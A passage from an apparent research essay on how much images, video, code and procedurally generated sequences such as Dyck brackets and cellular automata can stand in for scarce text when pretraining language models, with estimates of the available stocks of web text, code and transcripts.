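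The effect depended greatly on the design of the network, however, so an equivalence factor for images describes the model as much as the data. Each layer of these models has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the experiments above, text and images shared the attention part but had separate feed-forward parts. When they shared both, plain backgrounds raised text perplexity by 0.272 instead of lowering it by 0.211. When they shared neither, and also had separate final normalisation layers, the effect nearly vanished. The way images were encoded also mattered: feeding in raw pixels lowered perplexity by 0.266, while using separate encoders for viewing and generating images lowered it by only 0.024.

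All of these runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary by chance. The improvement from plain backgrounds appeared with all four ways of encoding images, so it is fairly credible. The increases for video and photographs are much smaller and could be due to chance. Tong and colleagues found a slight decrease with video, after about ten times as much training.

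Together, the experiments suggest that natural images and video have a factor of about zero for text loss, and a slightly negative one in some designs. At a factor of zero, even an unlimited stock of photographs would not extend the supply of text. The experiments described here do not provide a comparable measurement of text loss alone for speech without transcripts. Transcribing the speech makes that measurement unnecessary, because a transcript is ordinary text.

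### Spatial and visual tasks

The same data can help a great deal with other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their models on spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as finding a route through a maze from a written description. Models trained with 75 billion multimodal tokens did consistently better than text-only models on two sets of these problems, and the advantage grew with model size.

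On the whole spatial test, the largest model averaged 42.1% late in training, higher than the text-only model scored at any recorded checkpoint. No finite factor describes this gain, as with the translation task that Petty and colleagues used for code. But the model with 50 billion multimodal tokens scored 36.6%, lower than the text-only model. A real benefit should not disappear in the middle of the range, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

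The padding comparison gives better evidence that the images themselves matter, because the text accompanying images may also describe places and positions. In that comparison, images helped the largest model most consistently with locating objects, navigating and planning with symbols, tasks that require remembering an arrangement or updating it step by step. Gains in geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense were less consistent. These gains are unlikely to come from the effect that plain colours and noise had on the models that generate images, because the models in this comparison never had to predict the images.

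Replacing specialised training examples with other data can sometimes improve a model's performance on the specialised task. Tong and colleagues compared training on 100 billion tokens of questions about images with training on mixes of 20 billion tokens of those questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All three mixes gave better results than the questions alone, so each kind of other data had an average factor above 1 in this experiment. In a similar test, replacing half of 100 billion tokens of robot navigation data with video improved the model's ability to plan a route.

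For a fixed amount of visual data, adding text also lowered the error in generated images and made them match their descriptions better. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that adding up to 200 billion text tokens to 50 billion tokens of visual data improved scores in all four groups of questions about images. It also found that adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered language scores, while adding images for the model to generate had no clear effect on language.

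Text extends the supply of visual data much better than visual data extend the supply of text. Longpre and colleagues found the same asymmetry between some pairs of languages, and it affects how developers should interpret claims of synergy. A developer who wants one model to handle both text and images will still include images. For runs of 1 trillion tokens, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* settled on a mix of 70% text, 25% captioned images for learning to describe images, and 5% for learning to generate them. Because that mix is a compromise between several abilities, its 30% share of visual data is not a break-even share for text.

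### Larger models and closely paired data

One objection to a factor of zero is that all of the 2026 models are small by current standards. For example, Tong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on 1 trillion tokens that had 13.5 billion parameters but used only 1.5 billion for each token. If photographs compete with text for capacity, a much larger model should lose less performance to the competition, and any benefit might then become visible. The law of Aghajanyan and colleagues predicts this, and their 30-billion-parameter model supports it for the average of speech and text.

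Results on ordinary text show little sign of such a change so far. In the padding comparison, the gap on ordinary text stayed within about 0.1% of zero for models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, while the advantage on captions grew steadily with compute. Less competition would only remove the harm. For the factor to become positive, models would also have to learn something from images that improves their prediction of ordinary text and that they could not learn as well from the text itself.

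Larger models need much more visual data for visual abilities. From their fits for models that use all their parameters for every token, Tong and colleagues calculate that the ideal amount of visual data grows faster with model size than the ideal amount of text. The ideal ratio of visual data to text would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. These are long extrapolations, and they describe how much visual data a model needs to predict images well. They support collecting more images and video, but they don't show that these would make up for missing text.

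Another objection is that unrelated images are a poor test because a model can connect pictures to language only when the two appear together. Most of the visual data in the noise experiment had no text attached, but the other experiments did include paired data. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, captioned images worsened text perplexity more than video without words did. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, captioned images and illustrated documents did no harm and may have helped slightly. The illustrated documents could explain the difference, since their text is closer to ordinary prose than captions are, and Tong and colleagues did not include them.

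The 3% to 8% advantage on captions shows that pairing strengthens the link between a picture and its own text. But the padding comparison, which included the same pairs, found no improvement on other text. A stronger test would use documents in which the picture contains information that the surrounding text relies on but doesn't state, such as a diagram in a physics textbook. It would compare versions of these documents with the real images, with padding, and with images from unrelated documents by measuring the loss on new text about the same subjects.

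## Artificial sequences generated by simple rules

A program can also generate training data from a few simple rules, without any human text, images or recordings. These sequences contain no words or facts, but unlike random noise, they have a structure that a model can learn. Researchers usually train a model on them briefly before ordinary pre-training on text, in a stage called pre-pretraining. The supply is unlimited and quick to generate. An ordinary processor took only minutes to produce all the data used in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). How useful such data is for training remains an open question.

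### Nested brackets and cellular automata

A Dyck language consists of all correctly matched sequences of brackets. Here is an example with three types of bracket:

( [ ] { } )

In a Dyck sequence, the most recently opened bracket must close first. After { ( ), for example, only the curly bracket can close next. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to look back to the matching opening bracket, which may be far away in a long sequence. Researchers typically use 64 or 128 types of bracket and write each bracket as a number. In a variant called shuffle Dyck, brackets of different types may cross, as in ( [ ) ].

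A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to the same rule. Under Rule 110, a well-known example, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. One starting row develops like this:

00000010 → 00000110 → 00001110 → 00011010

Lee and colleagues used a richer version, in which each cell of a 12 × 12 grid has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Each block of four cells becomes one token, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains about 54 successive grids. Every sequence uses a new random network, so the model must infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

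### What a small first dose is worth

Most recent work follows *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), in which Michael Hu, Jackson Petty and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on shuffle Dyck before training it on text. The model then needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a model trained only on 1.6 billion tokens of text. By the end of training, however, its loss was about 0.6% lower (a difference of roughly 0.02). Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on about 6% more text would reduce loss by the same amount. The formula describes other models, but the gap between 33% and 6% suggests that token savings calculated from the end of a single training curve can be misleading.

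Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended the idea to simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary data. Adding artificial tokens equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of that data improved the results. In a separate comparison, models trained first on artificial sequences needed 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics problems to reach the usual loss. In tests on small models, the benefit depended on the sequences' structure and disappeared when the team shuffled the tokens within each sequence.

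Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, most of them first on 164 million automaton tokens and then on text. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, this training on automaton tokens lowered perplexity by 8.6% at 400 million parameters and by 5.8% at 3 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the improvement was 4% at 1.6 billion parameters and 6% at 3 billion, but the larger model was also trained on more text.

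They also report a speed-up, defined as:

Speed-up = T₀/(X + T)

T₀ is the number of text tokens on which the ordinary model trains. X is the number of artificial tokens, and T is the number of text tokens that the other model then needs to reach the same loss. The text saved is T₀ − T, and dividing it by X gives the average factor:

| Parameters | T₀ | Speed-up | Text saved | Text saved per artificial token |
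|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 1.3 | 7.5 billion | 46 |
| 3 billion | 98 billion | 1.6 | 37 billion | 225 |

These factors are far higher than any measured for code or images. Training first on automata also worked better than training first on an equal number of text tokens, or even on 1.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. But a first stage of text had almost no effect. In one comparison, perplexity on OpenWebText was 14.66 without a first stage, 14.66 or 14.69 after text, and 13.82 after automata. The 164 million text tokens added less than 2% to the 9 billion that followed, and a separate stage may be a poor way to use text. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, researchers at Cohere, University College London and MIT found that resetting the optimizer between two stages of text raised the final loss. The comparison therefore shows that automata make a better first stage than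 text, but not that an automaton token is worth more than a text token in ordinary training.

### Why further doses are worth less

Each automaton token can't keep replacing 225 text tokens as more are added. At that rate, about 440 million automaton tokens would replace all 98 billion tokens of text, and the model would learn English without training on any. The factor is high partly because few automaton tokens were used. If half as many had replaced the same amount of text, the average factor would have been 450.

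The marginal factor is more informative, and it appears to fall quickly. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of automaton tokens, the benefit peaked at an intermediate number for automata with ten or fifteen states per cell, so an additional token near the peak added nothing. For automata with two states per cell, the benefit kept growing over the range tested, so the limit depends on the kind of sequence. Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of artificial tokens and the gain.

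A likely reason is that a model can learn only a few general skills from sequences generated by simple rules, such as looking back for a match or inferring a rule from examples. Once it has these skills, more sequences add little, and none contain vocabulary or facts. Barnett's transfer gap describes the same limit, since part of the loss falls only with more data from the target.

### Gains that vary between runs and baselines

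Hu and colleagues' 33% saving came from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested bracket languages before text in English and five other European languages. Each model trained on about 33 million bracket tokens and 655 million text tokens, and the team repeated every set-up with three random seeds. For the smallest models, they report 48 combinations of human language, tokenizer and bracket language:

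| Outcome over three runs | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All three gained | 20 |
| Some gained and some lost | 22 |
| All three lost | 6 |

Twenty combinations showed gains in all three runs, compared with about six expected if each run were a coin toss, so there is probably some benefit on average. However, the runs are not independent, because several bracket languages share the same text-only baseline. Seven of the 20 consistent gains were in English. One set-up, nested brackets of 128 types with the Llama tokenizer, helped in every run for all six languages, but results for the larger models were mixed.

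*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* raises the more serious objection that the baseline may have been weak. The researchers first reproduced the automaton result, with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then gave the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, much smaller random starting values. Both models improved, but the text-only model improved more, which closed the gap.

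Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out explanations of this kind. A 400-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 17.83 without training on automata and 16.32 with it. Two ways of imitating the starting weights of a pre-trained model, without training on automata, gave 17.77 and 17.81. These controls show that simple statistics of the transferred weights don't explain the gain. But the token embeddings are not transferred, because the model needs new ones for text, so the controls probably didn't correct the weakness in the baseline.

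The Cohere-led team also compared runs with equal compute, using 1%, 5% or sometimes 10% of it for artificial data. Using all of it for text was never worse. This also held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, where the alternative runs included half a billion artificial tokens. With only 100 million unique text tokens, repeating the text gave a lower loss than using any of the artificial sequences. However, by the usual 6ND estimate of training compute, models of the sizes tested could make only two or three passes over the text, and repeated text still has most of its value at that point. Artificial data might compare better if text were scarce enough to require ten or twenty passes.

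### Retrieval instead of grammar

Hu and colleagues thought that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar because clauses nest in a similar way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, using about 1.05 billion artificial tokens and four mixtures of pre-training data, three of which included code and mathematics.

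A first stage of training on shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten benchmarks, measured after 21 billion tokens of ordinary data, by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. An equally long first stage of ordinary text changed the average by at most 0.4 points in either direction. In a longer run with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. The benefit persisted in larger models, although one of the four mixtures showed no gain at 3 billion parameters.

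The models improved more consistently at recalling earlier text than at grammar. They got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all twelve combinations of model size and mixture, and in seven of these the gain exceeded its variation between checkpoints. Benchmark gains were also largest where the answer depends on an earlier passage. When the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, the gain exceeded its variation between checkpoints in only one combination, so better grammar does not explain the improvement.

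Other artificial tasks support this account. Neural cellular automata, which have no nested structure, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters, about as much as brackets. Removing duplicates from a list, which doesn't require finding a particular earlier position, lowered it by 7.2 points. Yet the same task helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used sequences of at most 128 tokens and trained the model only on the answers, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues filled a context of 4,096 tokens. These differences in design may matter as much as the task.

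Lee and colleagues also found that, after training on automata, a model had 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases too, so a model can eventually learn this skill without artificial data.

### A head start or a lasting saving

Consider a model that trains on a fixed dose of artificial data and then on T tokens of text. The dose could extend the text in two ways:

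Head start: D_eff = T + H

Lasting saving: D_eff = m · T

If the dose of artificial sequences gives a head start, it replaces a fixed number of text tokens, H, however long training continues. If it instead gives a lasting saving, it multiplies the value of all the text by m, so the number of tokens saved grows with the budget.

A single result can fit either a fixed head start (H) or a lasting proportional saving (m). In Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest runs with 3 billion parameters, one model trained on brackets averaged 62.3 on benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of ordinary data, while the model without brackets had reached only 62.0 after 84 billion. If that 0.3-point difference is reliable, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens, or about 20 for each artificial token. That could mean an H of 21 billion or an m of 1.33. For a developer with 15 trillion tokens of text, the head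 start would add the equivalent of 0.14% more text, while the lasting saving would add 33%, or 5 trillion tokens.

Longer training can show whether artificial sequences give a small head start, worth a fixed number of text tokens, or a lasting saving, which cuts the text needed by a constant fraction. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on ten times as much text divides the reduction in loss by about 23 if the benefit is a small head start, but only by 2.3 if it is a lasting saving.

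Several results suggest that the saving lasts. In Lee and colleagues' run on 98 billion tokens, the relative gain in perplexity held steady and the speed-up grew. Yamaguchi and colleagues' advantage on the same mixture was 1.1 points at 21 billion tokens and 1.2 at 100 billion. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which used formal logical derivations as the first stage, reports that the resulting differences between a model's layers persisted through 100 billion tokens of text. But these differences may not improve performance, and a steady gap in perplexity could also arise if something permanently handicapped the baseline, such as poor starting values. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values either.

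The evidence for a head start comes from better-controlled experiments on smaller models. When the Cohere-led team chose the best starting values for each method and added artificial data to a fixed amount of text, the data helped at 50 and 100 million text tokens but gave no advantage at 1 billion. The models also gradually forgot the artificial tasks during training on text. Mixing the same sequences into the text throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the loss on text.

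Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, found a similar decline when they used a language model to search for better generating programs. They tested the programs on models with 690,000 parameters. After 2,000 steps of training on ordinary data, the best programs led other artificial curricula by 0.78 to 1.55 in perplexity, but after 20,000 steps they led by only 0.06 to 0.14. This drop of more than tenfold is closer to the pattern of a head start, although the models were tiny and the comparison was between kinds of artificial data.

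A head start is therefore the more likely explanation for the results on text loss. The evidence for a lasting saving is stronger on tasks that depend on retrieval, but it comes from benchmark scores and from comparisons with baselines whose starting values nobody has tuned at that scale.

A direct test would train pairs of models on, for example, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion text tokens, with and without the same amount of artificial data. Each model would need a complete learning-rate schedule, separately tuned starting values and repeated runs with different random seeds. A plot of D_eff − T against T would be flat if the artificial data gave a head start and would rise if it gave a lasting saving. The loss measurements would have to be accurate to within a few thousandths, because at 1 trillion tokens an H of 21 billion would lower the loss by only about 0.0006, compared with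 0.008 for an m of 1.33.

The same experiment should include doses ten and a hundred times larger. If H stayed the same, artificial sequences beyond the first dose would be of no further use, even though the supply is unlimited. If H grew with the dose, more sequences could replace more text, but training on them would take more compute.

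## How much code and other non-text data exists

Programs can generate unlimited artificial sequences, but people have written a limited amount of code and recorded a limited number of images and sounds. The amount of existing code limits how far it can extend the supply of text, however useful each code token is for training.

### From worth to supply

Suppose a developer has T unique text tokens and could add X unique tokens of other data. The supply then grows by a factor of:

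Gain = 1 + ρ · min(X, s·T/(1 − s))/T

Here ρ is the average equivalence factor and s is the break-even share. Other data reaches a share s of the mix at s·T/(1 − s) tokens. The developer uses this amount or the whole stock X, whichever is smaller. Multiplying by ρ converts the tokens used into equivalent text tokens, and dividing by T gives the result as a fraction of the existing text.

If each code token counts as one text token, doubling the supply takes as many code tokens as there are text tokens, even if a break-even share of 50% holds at any scale.

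The formula leaves out any benefit from data beyond the break-even share. Code with a constant factor of 0.3 has no break-even share above zero, so s should stand for the largest share at which that factor still holds.

### Text on the web

In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated these stocks, in trillions of tokens:

| Stock | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
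| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, from which developers draw most open training datasets. The indexed web is everything that search engines list. To measure it, the team looked up how many results Google reported for each of 100 words. They compared these counts with how often the words occur in a large sample of web text, which gave an index of about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

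250 billion · 7,000/4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median of 510 trillion tokens allows for uncertainty in each of these inputs. The same calculation for the 75 billion unique addresses in Common Crawl gives the 130 trillion in the table.

Villalobos and colleagues used a different method for the whole web. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled this amount to the number of internet users in other years, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, much of it on social networks and other sites that search engines can't read. The researchers doubt that developers could use much of the text from these sites, because using it would violate users' privacy, its quality is probably lower, and competing companies each control a part.

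Much of the indexed web is also unsuitable for training. The team is 95% certain that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. Applied to the median estimate, this range leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. The team based the lower end on an experiment in which the best model was trained on about a tenth of the original Common Crawl text, and adding the rest helped no more than repeating the best tenth would have.

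The best-known figure from this work is Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes the benefit of training on the same text several times. Code can also be repeated, so comparing this figure with a count of unique code tokens would make code look scarcer than it is.

### Public code

The Stack v2 is the best-documented large collection of code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, calls it the current industry standard. The BigCode project, an open collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built it from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves public source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project took the latest version of the main branch of every GitHub repository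 that the archive held in September 2023. Removing duplicates and filtering left a training set of over 900 billion unique tokens.

That total includes discussions of bugs, documentation, and some datasets of mathematics and ordinary language, as well as code. The code files in 32 popular languages come to 1,923 gigabytes. In tests by Villalobos and colleagues, common tokenizers produced one token for every 2.5 to 3.8 characters of GitHub code, so these files hold roughly 510 to 760 billion tokens. Before filtering, the deduplicated files in the same languages came to 6,457 gigabytes, or 1.7 to 2.6 trillion tokens.

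About half of the volume that Lozhkov and colleagues filtered out was HTML, the markup language of web pages. They kept only 4% of the HTML, from files in which visible text made up at least a fifth of the code. With markup and scripts included, web pages are 10 to 20 times as large as their plain text, which implies thousands of trillions of tokens. The BigCode filters suggest that very little of this material is useful beyond the text it displays.

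Licences also limit the stock of code. The first version of BigCode's dataset, introduced in *The Stack* (2022), included only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. According to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), a report on a model trained partly on this dataset, BigCode started with 220.92 million repositories containing 5.28 billion unique files. These files took up 92.36 terabytes, of which BigCode eventually released 6.4 terabytes, or about 7%.

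For the second version, BigCode also accepted files for which it found no licence. It still excluded commercial code and copyleft code, whose licences require derived works to carry the same terms. In the 32 languages, the deduplicated collection grew from 876 to 6,457 gigabytes. Some of the growth comes from wider coverage of GitHub, so it is unclear how much the unlicensed files added. They probably added a lot, and a developer who needs explicit permission for every file would have much less code to use. Copyleft code would add less, since Lozhkov and colleagues describe its volume as relatively low.

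### Copies and old versions

Software Heritage holds 30.2 billion distinct file contents, according to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026). The full version of The Stack v2 contains just over 3 billion files, according to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025). The Software Heritage count is a poor measure of how much new code there is to learn from, because the archive gains another distinct content whenever a programmer changes one line and saves the file, even though nearly all of the file is unchanged.

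Chopra measured how much text repeats across file versions in a random sample of 306 public repositories. The history of a typical repository held as much text as 19 copies of its current code. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because no two versions of a file are identical. BigCode's near-duplicate filter, which keeps one file from each group of similar files, reduced the history to about twice the size of the current code. Including histories in training data would therefore roughly double the code available from a typical repository, though part of the increase would still be older versions of the same files.

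Programmers also copy code between repositories. Chopra cites an earlier study that found that 70% of GitHub files were clones. Multiplying the number of repositories by their average size will therefore give an estimate of unique code that is several times too high.

Version histories may be more useful for teaching a model how programmers edit code. Training sets for this purpose include the text of each change. Chopra mentions one for the model Seed-Coder that has about 100 billion tokens, which adds about a tenth to a stock of a trillion.

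### What recent models used

The German Soofi project took much of the code for its language model from Common Crawl instead of GitHub, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary methods of extracting text from web pages destroy the indentation of programs, so the chip maker Nvidia had built a separate collection with a method that preserves it. The part that Soofi used holds 427.9 billion tokens, including the tutorials and forum answers around the code.

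The software company JetBrains trained its model Mellum 2 partly on permissively licensed code from public repositories. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) states that three passes over this code contributed about 958 billion tokens, which implies about 320 billion unique tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives about 600 billion tokens for code arranged by whole repositories, in a corpus that runs to September 2025.

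| Collection | Unique tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2, training set | over 900 billion | Code, discussions, documentation, other text |
| The Stack v2, 32 languages | 510–760 billion | Filtered files |
| The Stack v2, 32 languages | 1.7–2.6 trillion | Deduplicated files before filtering |
| Soofi | 428 billion | Programming pages from Common Crawl |
| Mellum 2 | about 320 billion | Permissively licensed files |
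| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 600 billion | Repository-level data from GitHub |

These collections overlap, so adding their sizes would count many files twice. They are consistent with a total of roughly 1 trillion tokens of filtered public code, or 2 to 3 trillion with looser filters. GitHub has grown since 2023, but the later collections are no larger than The Stack v2, which suggests that quality and licences limit their size more than the number of repositories does.

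The share of code in a training run can be much higher than these stocks suggest. Code made up 23% of the data in Mellum 2's first training phase, 42% in the second and 59% in the third. In total, code accounted for about 3.6 trillion of the run's 10.65 trillion tokens, or eleven times the unique raw code. Repeated passes account for part of the difference, and machine-written data and web pages that contain code account for most of the rest.

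Soofi's data follow the same pattern. Code was 14.6% of the mix that the team prepared for the first phase, or about 3.4 trillion tokens, and 16.4% of the mix for the second. The team repeated its code two or three times, so it had at most about 1.5 trillion unique code tokens, an unstated share of which was synthetic. The percentage of code in a mix is therefore not enough to work out how much unique code exists.

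### Private repositories

All of these counts leave out private repositories. Companies keep most of their own software there, so there could well be more private code than public code. However, Villalobos and colleagues' objections to using private messages apply here too. The owners did not write the code for others to train on, and no single AI developer has access to all of it. A large software company could train on its own code, and a hosting company could ask its customers for permission, but either would gain only a small fraction of the total. The formula should therefore use the X that one developer can obtain.

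### Code written by AI

Language models can also write code, and the quantity of this code is less of an obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. If a fiftieth of that were code, the code would roughly match the stock of filtered public code.

Developers already use models to turn existing code into additional training data. Droste and colleagues trained on five kinds of such data:

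- reviews that criticise a program and suggest improvements
- questions and answers about it
- rewritten versions
- dialogues that explain it step by step
- translations into other programming languages

Kojic and colleagues found that synthetic code data can effectively complement raw code, particularly in smaller models of their type.

Synthetic code has an advantage over other synthetic text because developers can run it. The Qwen Team created about 800,000 verified tasks by inserting bugs into existing programs and keeping a bug only if the program failed its tests with the bug and passed them without it. Passing a test shows that a program works, but not that it contains anything new. For example, a Python translation of a Java program adds tokens but repeats an algorithm that the model has already seen.

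There are other reasons not to count AI-written code at full value. The Qwen Team used as little synthetic data as they could, because relying on it heavily may make a model too specialised and its answers less varied. Villalobos and colleagues warn that models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose rare features of the original data, although mixing in human data reduces the problem. Epoch AI calculates that generating high-quality synthetic data for a model with ten times the training compute of its predecessor would take about as much compute as training the new model.

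The measured factors for code don't show how much AI-written code would help with ordinary text. The closest evidence comes from Aryabumi and colleagues, who tested a small set of verified Python problems in a mix with plenty of text and found that it improved reasoning by only 2%. No experiment supports assuming that several trillion tokens of AI-written code would have a factor of 1, or that the factor would stay the same as the amount grows.

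AI-written code also makes later counts of human code less reliable. Lozhkov and colleagues note that GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had over 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024. Part of any growth in the stock of public code since then is AI-written, and repositories rarely mark which lines came from such tools.

### How images and video became text tokens

The stocks of images and video in the first table look large enough to matter, but their estimated size depends on the conversion into text tokens. One early study estimated that a small image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean of these two extremes and valued an image at about 30 text tokens. At that value, the roughly 10 trillion photographs taken over ten years amount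 to 300 trillion tokens.

The estimate of ten trillion covers pictures that people took, whether or not they published them. Many exist only on private phones, so the comparable stock of text would include private messages.

The team counted each second of video as 30 tokens, the same as an image. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 1 trillion seconds a year. Ten years of uploads would therefore come to about 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. The team then divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate the total for all video. The stated inputs should give about 4,000 trillion tokens, not the published 1,350 trillion. This error matters less than the assumption of 30 tokens per second, which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

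Epoch AI revised the conversion in a later analysis of how large training runs could become by 2030. Its introduction states that images, video and audio could moderately contribute to scaling, "plausibly tripling the data available for training". The central guess in the analysis is 22 text tokens for each image or second of video, with a range from 2 to 290. The figure of 22 comes from an efficient encoder that represents an image with 32 tokens, each chosen from a list of 2¹¹ entries. A typical text tokenizer chooses from 2¹⁶, so each image token carries less information:

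32 · 11/16 = 22

The upper limit comes from applying the same adjustment to another encoder, which uses 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2¹⁸. Other figures considered were the price OpenAI charged for processing an image, which equaled the price of 255 text tokens, the speed of speech, and the size of compressed video files. These figures measure how compactly an image can be stored or what a company charges to process it. The conversion therefore rests on token counts and doesn't measure how much text a model could do without after training on an image.

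Even as a count, the central guess falls short of tripling. Epoch AI assumes about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, alongside 500 trillion tokens of text:

| Text tokens per image or second | Visual data in text tokens | Total relative to text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 trillion | 1.1 times |
| 22 | 440 trillion | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 1,000 trillion | 3 times |
| 290 | 5,800 trillion | 12.6 times |

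In the same analysis, audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion tokens, which brings the central estimate of the total to about twice the amount from text alone. A total of three times the text is within the range of the estimates, but it requires almost 50 tokens per image.

These totals assume a factor of 1 in the supply formula for every converted token. If a model represents an image with 256 tokens, each image token would need a factor of about 0.09 for the image to be worth 22 text tokens, but experiments on ordinary text have found a factor of about zero for natural images. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is too little research on transfer between kinds of data to conclude that it would be useful.

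### Transcripts and scientific data

Recorded speech is a more promising source because developers can transcribe it. Epoch AI cites an index of 143 million podcast episodes, totaling about 350 billion seconds. At three tokens per second, their transcripts would come to about 1 trillion tokens, as much as the filtered public code.

Transcribed video could provide more tokens. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 14 billion YouTube videos, averaging 615 seconds each. If someone spoke throughout every video, the transcripts would hold about 26 trillion tokens. The real amount of new text is certainly lower, since many videos contain music or little speech, and some speakers read from text that is already online. Even a third of that total would be several times the stock of public code. A developer would need access to the recordings and would have to filter the transcripts as strictly as web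 text.

Raw counts of scientific data can greatly overstate how much of it is distinct. Astronomy and genomics together produce several million terabytes a year, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to about 10^18 tokens, or a million trillion. But at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between individuals, so sequencing more people mostly repeats the same data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's biological sequences amount to only tens of trillions of tokens after deduplication.

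### Counting the same tokens twice

Web text already contains much of the data that developers might add to it. The 428 billion tokens of programming pages that Soofi used come from Common Crawl, so they are already part of the 130 trillion in the table of web stocks, and adding them to that total would count them twice. Extracting them with better formatting may make them more useful but does not create new tokens. Only code that is absent from web text, such as most files in repositories, belongs in X.

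Other languages are also already counted in T, because the estimates of web text by Villalobos and colleagues cover all languages. A developer can treat them as additional data only after reducing T to its English part. Villalobos and colleagues report that about 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English, so for the indexed web, T would be about 230 trillion tokens and X about 280 trillion. The gain would depend on the factor between languages, which was slightly negative for the average pair that Longpre and colleagues studied.

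Transcripts and image captions can also be counted twice when they already appear on web pages. Repositories contain documentation that their authors also publish as websites, so comparing whole files will miss some of the overlap.

### Two developers with the same code

Suppose that one developer has 100 trillion text tokens and another has a curated set of 15 trillion. Both can add 5 trillion code tokens, each worth one text token, and the break-even share is one half. The limit s·T/(1 − s) is then 100 trillion for the first developer and 15 trillion for the second. Both have less code than that, so the stock determines the gain:

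Large collection: 1 + 5/100 = 1.05

Curated collection: 1 + 5/15 ≈ 1.33

The code adds 5% in one case and 33% in the other. The stock of 5 trillion is generous, since it is about twice the deduplicated public code before filtering. The table also shows the gains with 1 trillion code tokens, and with a factor of 0.3, assuming that this factor holds at the shares shown:

| Text tokens | Code tokens | Share of code | Gain at factor 1 | Gain at factor 0.3 |
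|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 4.8% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 25% | 33% | 10% |
| 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 15 trillion | 1 trillion | 6.3% | 6.7% | 2% |

To double the larger collection, the first developer would need 100 trillion code tokens, about 100 times the stock of filtered public code. The developer would run out of code long before reaching the break-even share, so that share hardly matters in this case.

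The second developer should apply the same quality standard to both kinds of data. Someone who has kept only the best tenth of web text can't fairly add every file on GitHub. Many curated collections also already include code. Epoch AI describes the largest datasets known in 2024 as about 15 trillion tokens of text and code together. If 17% of such a dataset is code, the share that Aryabumi and colleagues report for Llama 3, only about 12.5 trillion tokens are text. In that case, the developer has already used some of the code that the calculation adds.

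## How far extra data postpones a shortage of text

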